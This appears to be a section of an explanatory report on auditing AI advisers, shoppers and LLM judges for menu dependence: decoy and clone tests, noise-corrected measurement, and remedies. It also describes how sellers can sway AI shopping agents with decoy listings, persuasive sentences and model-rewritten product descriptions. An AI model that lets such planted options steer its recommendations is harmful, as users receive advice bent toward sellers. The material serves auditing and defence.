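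Publishing the details could also help sellers exploit them. A 2019 EU regulation on how platforms treat businesses, which the European Commission proposed to repeal in November 2025, required similar disclosures to sellers. It excused platforms from revealing information that would, with reasonable certainty, let someone harm consumers by manipulating search results. A statement that listing a worse copy of a product raises the original's rank would fall under this exemption. Telling a shopper that a particular copy changed her recommendation lets her discount it, but publishing the general statement teaches sellers to add such copies.

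## Testing a system for menu dependence and reducing it

A provider has to detect menu dependence before disclosing or correcting it. In the basic test, an auditor asks the adviser to choose between X and Y, adds a third option, asks again and compares the answers. Most of the work is choosing the third options and separating their effect from the effects of list order and chance.

### Building the test menus

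The auditor starts with focal pairs that the adviser finds nearly equal, since an added option rarely reverses a clear preference. Rajput and colleagues picked theirs using separate calls, which they left out of the measurements. This matters because some pairs look close in one run only by luck. If the auditor reused that run as the baseline, those pairs would tend to look less close in the next run, and the change would look like an effect of the added option. Including a few pairs with a clear favorite also helps show whether a longer list weakens all of the adviser's preferences in proportion.

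The auditor adds six kinds of option to each pair, one at a time: a decoy for X, a decoy for Y, an option worse than both, a clone, an unrelated option, and an option that is best in one respect but poor otherwise. Different additions change the recommendation under different rules, so the pattern of changes is evidence about which rule, if any, the adviser follows.

In the saver's example, fund X gains £8 if interest rates fall and £2 if they rise, while fund Y gains £4 if they fall and £5 if they rise. The table shows which of the two ranks higher under three rules. One of these, maximin safety, measures how far each option is above the worst one on the list.

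| Added fund | Its gains | Highest average gain | Minimax regret | Maximin safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | X | X | tie |
| Decoy for X | £6 or £1 | X | X | X |
| Decoy for Y | £3 or £4 | X | X | Y |
| Worse than both | £3 or £1 | X | X | tie |
| Copy of Y | £4 or £5 | X | X | tie |
| Best in one state | £0 or £9 | X | Y | Y |

If a company says its adviser minimises regret but a decoy changes the recommendation, the company's description is wrong. If an adviser scores each fund separately, none of these additions should change its recommendation.

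Language models seldom match a rule this closely, but the pattern of shifts still helps to narrow down the cause. If each decoy helps the option that beats it, the adviser shows the attraction effect. If each decoy hurts the option it resembles, the adviser shows repulsion or a similarity effect. If both decoys move the odds towards X, resemblance can't be the cause, and the auditor should look at the length of the list or the wording. The unrelated option serves as a control, because any shift it causes probably comes from lengthening the list. The auditor should compare the other five shifts with that one.

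Adding a clone of an option helps distinguish two accounts of how an adviser compares options. Under Luce's condition, adding an exact copy of Y leaves the odds of X to Y unchanged, so the log-odds of X against the two copies combined fall by ln 2, or about 0.69. Amos Tversky's 1972 theory of *elimination by aspects* describes a chooser who repeatedly picks a feature and drops every option that lacks it. Y and its copy have the same features, so they are kept or dropped together and split Y's old share. The log-odds of X to Y then rise by 0.69, while the log-odds of X against the two copies combined stay the same. When Rajput and colleagues paraphrased the wrong label, the results for Jev, the commercial labelling model, fell between these two predictions.

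The auditor should run every menu in every order, and make each call at least twice to see how much the answers vary when the input stays the same. With six added options, this takes 76 calls per pair, or 7,600 for a hundred pairs. The main experiments on Jev took 284,463 calls and cost $6.79. An adviser that reasons at length costs far more per call, and one that returns only a choice needs many more repeats, because the auditor must estimate the probabilities by counting choices. Rajput and colleagues also reran the original pairs at the end to check that Jev hadn't changed during the experiment.

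The results for each order are worth keeping as well as the average. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, a study of AI shoppers, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) point out that an agent that always picks the first of two products will choose each half the time when averaged over both orders, which looks like indifference. They left Llama 3.1 (8B) out of their comparison of models because it picked the first product in about 97% of trials.

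### Measuring the shift

Suppose an adviser picks X over Y 60% of the time, averaged over both listing orders. When a decoy for X is added to the list, it picks X 66% of the time, Y 30% and the decoy 4%. The odds of X to Y have risen from 1.5 to 2.2, and the log-odds from 0.405 to 0.788, a shift of 0.383. The probability of picking X has also risen, which violates regularity.

An auditor who recorded only the top choice would have missed this, because X leads on both lists. But a shift of the same size towards Y would reverse the recommendation for a pair that started at 55 to 45, so the auditor should record both shifts and reversals.

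Buchanan and Foster calculate their IIA score from a shift D with the formula 2/(1 + exp|D|), where a score of 1 means unchanged odds. Here the score is 2/(1 + 1.467), or 0.81. They used it only when the added option was worse than both options in the pair, but the same arithmetic works for any addition. Because the formula uses the absolute value of D, a shift of 0.383 towards Y would also score 0.81, so the auditor should report the direction separately.

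Chance could also have produced some of this shift. If the percentages came from 100 runs of each menu, its standard error would be about 0.30, so a shift of 0.383 would be weak evidence of any effect. With 1,000 runs of each, the standard error would be just under 0.10.

Jev reports probabilities directly, but they vary a little between identical calls. Rajput and colleagues therefore measured each menu twice and calculated

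shift² − (a² + b²)/2,

where a is the difference between the two measurements of the longer menu, and b is the difference between the two measurements of the original pair. If a is 0.20 and b is 0.16, the amount to subtract is (0.0400 + 0.0256)/2, or 0.0328. The squared shift is 0.1467, which leaves 0.1139, and the square root of that is about 0.34.

The correction works because random error inflates the squared shift, on average, by the sum of the two menus' error variances. The difference between two repeats of the same menu contains two independent errors, so its square averages twice that menu's error variance. Halving each menu's squared difference and adding the results therefore gives, on average, the right amount to subtract.

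This is true only on average, so 0.34 is not a reliable estimate for one pair. If a pair had a measured shift of 0.10 and both repeat differences were 0.20, the formula would even give a negative result, −0.03, which has no square root. The auditor has to average the corrected squares over many pairs, including the negative ones, and then take the square root. When Rajput and colleagues tried the formula on artificial data with no real shift, it averaged zero. Subtracting the size of the noise from the size of the shift gave results that were too high.

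Log-odds also become infinite when an option's probability is zero, and Jev's rounded probabilities often are zero. To prevent this, the researchers added 0.005 to each probability. They reached the same conclusions when they added 0.01 instead.

### Why no audit can cover every menu

Ten options can form 1,013 menus of two or more, and twenty can form over a million. An auditor can't test them all, and a system that passes the test on some menus may still fail it on others.

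In *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, Seshadri and Ugander (2020) prove a lower bound on how much data an auditor who sees only choices needs to test for IIA. The bound applies to tests that must reliably detect any violation above a given size, wherever it occurs. Ignoring factors that grow more slowly, the number of choices needed grows at least as fast as the square root of the combined length of all the menus. If the test covers every menu that n options can form, the combined length is n × 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 5,120 for ten options and more than 10 million for twenty. The number of choices needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of options.

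IIA is hard to test because it can fail in a huge number of unrelated ways. An adviser might satisfy it on every menu but one, and data from the others wouldn't reveal the exception. If the auditor only needs to detect violations among pairs, the minimum amount of data grows in proportion to the number of options. But this is a lower limit, and a test that efficient may not exist. Seshadri and Ugander also cite simulations in which the standard statistical tests of IIA often reject it when it is true, even with very large samples.

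These results concern the worst case. An auditor who looks for a likely failure, such as a response to decoys, may find one with little data. Finding no failure proves much less. The auditor can report how much particular additions to particular lists changed the odds, but can't certify that the adviser is free of menu dependence, so it makes sense to draw the test lists from those users actually see.

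### Scoring each option alone

The most direct remedy is to have the model judge each option without seeing the others. Rajput and colleagues tested this by asking Jev a yes/no question about each label, then choosing the label with the highest probability of "yes". With lists of up to 128 labels, the typical shift in the ratio of two labels' scores never exceeded 0.02 in log-odds, so the dependence had practically disappeared.

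But this method picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often than the ordinary question did. With 128 labels, its accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 84.9%. Ties explain little of the gap, because counting every tie as correct still left the yes/no method about 7 points behind. Rajput and colleagues recommend using the ordinary question to pick an answer and the yes/no questions for scores that can be compared between lists. A bank that hands uncertain queries to a human could use the yes/no scores to decide which queries to hand over, and the ordinary question to answer the rest.

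Scoring each option separately doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 2-billion-parameter model to score options either separately or together, then tested them on choices that software agents make. On one set of choices, the best version that scored options separately got 62.6% right, compared with 41.6% for the best that scored them together. But when the question was whether the available functions could handle a request, scoring them together was more accurate, at 75.9% to 60.9%. The researchers suspect that part of these differences comes from the answer format rather than from comparing options.

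Where the right answer depends on the list, no amount of training would fix a system that scores each option alone. Li, Shi and colleagues give the example of picking the tool with the middle fee. From fees of 10, 20 and 30, the answer is 20. If a tool costing 5 replaces the one costing 30, the answer is 10. The system's scores for the tools costing 10 and 20 don't change between the two lists, so it must get at least one answer wrong. *SOLAR* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, proves a similar result for systems that learn from data. If the true order of two items changes with the other items present, a scorer that doesn't take those other items into account learns only the average preference between the two.

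The same limitation rules out minimax regret. It would also make the diner order fish, because scoring the steak alone ignores the evidence about the kitchen that the frogs' legs provide. A developer can keep such evidence by adding it to the prompt for each option, for example "this kitchen also serves frogs' legs". The score will then depend on the menu again, but only through a fact that the developer chose and can show to the user.

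A model that sees the whole list may still not use it well. After general training, the version that read all the options together found the middle fee in only 35.7% of unfamiliar examples. Replacing a tenth of the training examples with tasks that require comparison raised this to 81.3%.

### Comparing options in pairs

Another remedy is to show the model two options at a time, so that no third option can affect its choice between them. The system must still combine these choices into one recommendation, and pairwise comparisons create other problems.

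Direct comparison can reward superficial features. Tripathi and colleagues had four models judge pairs of answers, then rewrote each losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its content. The rewriting changed about 35% of the verdicts when the models compared answers directly, but 9% when they scored each answer alone. When two answers were equally good, their separate scores tied 85 to 93% of the time, but the models declared a tie in at most 7.3% of direct comparisons, although the prompt allowed ties.

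Winning a comparison may therefore be very weak evidence of quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini scored each answer in a pair separately on a ten-point scale. The average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, and neither model scored one set of answers significantly higher overall. When the same models compared the answers directly, they picked winners but often changed their picks on repeated runs.

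Separate scores can also hide a real difference. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, so it often gave two answers the same score. GPT-5 then directly compared 3,662 tied pairs in which one answer was better by a reference standard, and reached 78.5% accuracy. These findings are compatible if direct comparison magnifies any difference between the answers, whether in quality or in tone. An adviser could score every option alone, compare only the leading ones directly, and tell the user when the result is close.

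The other problem is cycles. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) measures them with the *coefficient of consistency*, which is 1 minus the ratio of three-way cycles to the largest number possible. Thirty cases form 4,060 groups of three, of which at most 1,120 can be cycles, so a judge that produced 112 cycles would score 0.9. The researchers had three small models decide which of two homeless households should get housing first, or which of two emergency patients a doctor should see first. If the verdicts contain many cycles, a person's place in the queue depends partly on how the software happens to resolve them.

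A judge that invented a new random ranking for every run would have no cycles but would still be unreliable, so Pokharel and colleagues also measured how well separate runs agreed. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen had the most cycles on three of them, but its rankings agreed best between runs on all four. Agreement improved as the researchers ranked more cases, while the proportion of cycles hardly changed. An auditor can therefore estimate the proportion of cycles from a small sample, but needs the full procedure to judge how stable the final ranking is.

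A judge's choices alone may not show whether it prefers an option or the way that option is described. Suppose Y has a longer description than X and usually wins. Y may be better, or the judge may like long descriptions. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that if each option always appears with the same description, both explanations fit any set of comparisons equally well, however large. We can measure a preference for position by swapping the options, but to measure a preference for length we need short and long versions of the same content, or some trusted judgments of quality. The same applies to options an auditor adds. If a decoy works only in one of two wordings, its effect depends on its wording as well as its attributes.

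### Cleaning the list and fixing the baseline

Averaging over orders removes a preference for position but leaves the effect of the added option. The number of orders also grows quickly, from 120 for five options to 40,320 for eight, so for longer lists a developer has to use a sample. Where the order carries information, as in a treatment guideline, shuffling loses that information.

Before giving the model the list, a developer can also delete every option that is worse than another in all respects. This removes ordinary decoys and options like Buchanan and Foster's bad portfolio. But the seller of a $1.80 beer rated 50 can get around this filter by listing a beer rated 40 at $1.79. The decoy is a penny cheaper, so it isn't worse in all respects. Merging near-duplicates, which Rajput and colleagues recommend, has a similar weakness, because someone has to decide how close two options must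 be to be merged.

Deleting dominated options can create menu dependence, as it did for the arbitrator dividing an asset. This can't happen if the rule for the final choice always ranks an option above anything it dominates. Deletion can also discard information, since a dominated option may be evidence about whoever offers it. If a clinic still lists a treatment that other clinics dropped as unsafe, a patient might reasonably trust the clinic's other recommendations less.

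A fixed baseline prevents the list from changing what the adviser measures each option against. An adviser that minimises regret could compare each fund with the best on the whole market instead of the best on the saver's list. If Z is on the market, the rule ranks Y above X whether or not the saver lists Z. Whoever defines the market then controls the baseline, instead of whoever writes the list.

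The choice of baseline can greatly affect the ranking. Many evaluations of language models compare every model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model, called the *anchor*. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) finds that the choice of anchor matters as much as the choice of judge. For example, an anchor that loses to every other model doesn't help rank them. In the tuberculosis example, each of the three possible baselines gave a different ranking. A developer who uses a fixed baseline should therefore try several, and disclose the choice if it changes the advice.

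### Who controls the list

Even a well-audited model may receive its list of options from people who profit from its choice. Sellers can influence that choice by adding options and by how they describe them.

Buecheler and colleagues measured this influence in money. They showed an AI shopper two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one of them. They raised that product's price until the shopper chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, "our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a 12.9% higher price, or about $17 on $130 headphones. A recommendation from audio experts offset a 19.8% higher price for GPT-4o but only 1.6% for Claude Sonnet, partly because Claude Sonnet reacted more strongly to price.

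Counting choices at equal prices would have hidden most of these differences. For six of the sentences tested, GPT-4o chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time, but the value of those sentences ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. An auditor could measure a decoy's effect in the same way, by raising the price of X until the decoy no longer gives it an advantage. The method also works for list order, which the platform controls. Being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price for the price-sensitive models and 14.0% for GPT-4o mini. These percentages are rough because each product category had only six pairs.

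Real sellers may also adapt to the adviser. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes an experiment that an auditor could copy. An AI shopper chooses from eight products 200 times, with the positions shuffled each time. A second model, acting for one seller, is given the products' market shares and rewrites that seller's product description to attract the shopper, under instructions not to invent features. If the agent being tested browses real websites, the auditor could make such changes with ABxLab, Cherep and colleagues' system.

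A platform and its sellers can do more harm together than separately. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a market with six sellers, one platform and an artificial shopper whose biases followed a fixed formula. Consumers' gains from trade fell by 37.1% when the platform and sellers could both learn by trial and error what earned them most. The gains fell by 27.0% when only the platform could learn, and rose by 9.6% when only the sellers could. Sellers' tricks became harmful only when the platform ranked products entirely by what sellers paid. The shopper's preference for certain positions caused most of the harm, while decoys alone had almost no effect. These figures depend on the assumed biases, so they don't measure the harm in any real market. But they suggest that an auditor should examine how the platform orders its lists before looking for decoys.

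Even an accurate shortlist can harm a person who makes the final choice from it. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, analyse a theoretical market in which an AI assistant accurately picks the two best products for each shopper. Suppose A is worth £100 to a shopper and costs £60, while B is worth £80 and costs £42. A leaves her £40 better off and B only £38. If the price difference catches her attention and she gives it 15% too much weight, the £18 saving feels like £20.70, which is more than the £20 of value she gives up, so she buys B. Without the assistant, she would have compared A with C, which is worth £40 and costs £10, and bought A even with the same bias. In the full model, some shoppers end up worse off in this way even though A has become cheaper, while shoppers as a whole can still gain. An audit of a shortlist should therefore test what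 people choose from it as well as whether the ranking is accurate.

To investigate a suspicious recommendation later, the auditor needs to be able to reconstruct the menu. The provider should store:

- the full list as the model received it, including the order, wording and claimed attributes
- who supplied each option, and when
- any options that an earlier step removed, and why
- the model version, its settings, the rest of the prompt and the output.

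The source of each option is especially useful because it lets the auditor remove everything one seller supplied except the recommended product, run the adviser again and see whether the recommendation changes. The log should identify the company behind each listing, because a seller could plant a decoy under another name.

### Deciding what to do about it

If the audit finds an effect larger than the noise, the right response depends on what caused it. A reason someone thinks of after seeing the switch shouldn't count until someone has used it to correctly predict the adviser's choices from new lists. Until then, the dependence belongs in the last row of the table.

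| Source of the dependence | Example | What to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declared rule | The adviser minimises regret, and Z raises the best available gain | Do the choices follow the rule on new lists? Does the rule suit this user? Is Z genuine and available to her? | If so, keep the rule, and tell her what Z changed and what the adviser would recommend without it. If not, change the rule or remove Z. |
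| An acceptable reason, but no declared rule | A hospital's own list of treatments shows what it is equipped to do | Does the switch disappear when both prompts state the fact? Could a seller fake the evidence? | Write the reason down as a rule and test it. Meanwhile, give the user the reason along with both recommendations. |
| Neither | A worse copy of Y moves the recommendation from X to Y | Does the effect remain after averaging over orders? Which remedy removes it at the lowest cost in accuracy? | Apply the remedy and test again. If the effect remains, report X and Y as too close to call and don't present Y's features as the reason for the switch. |
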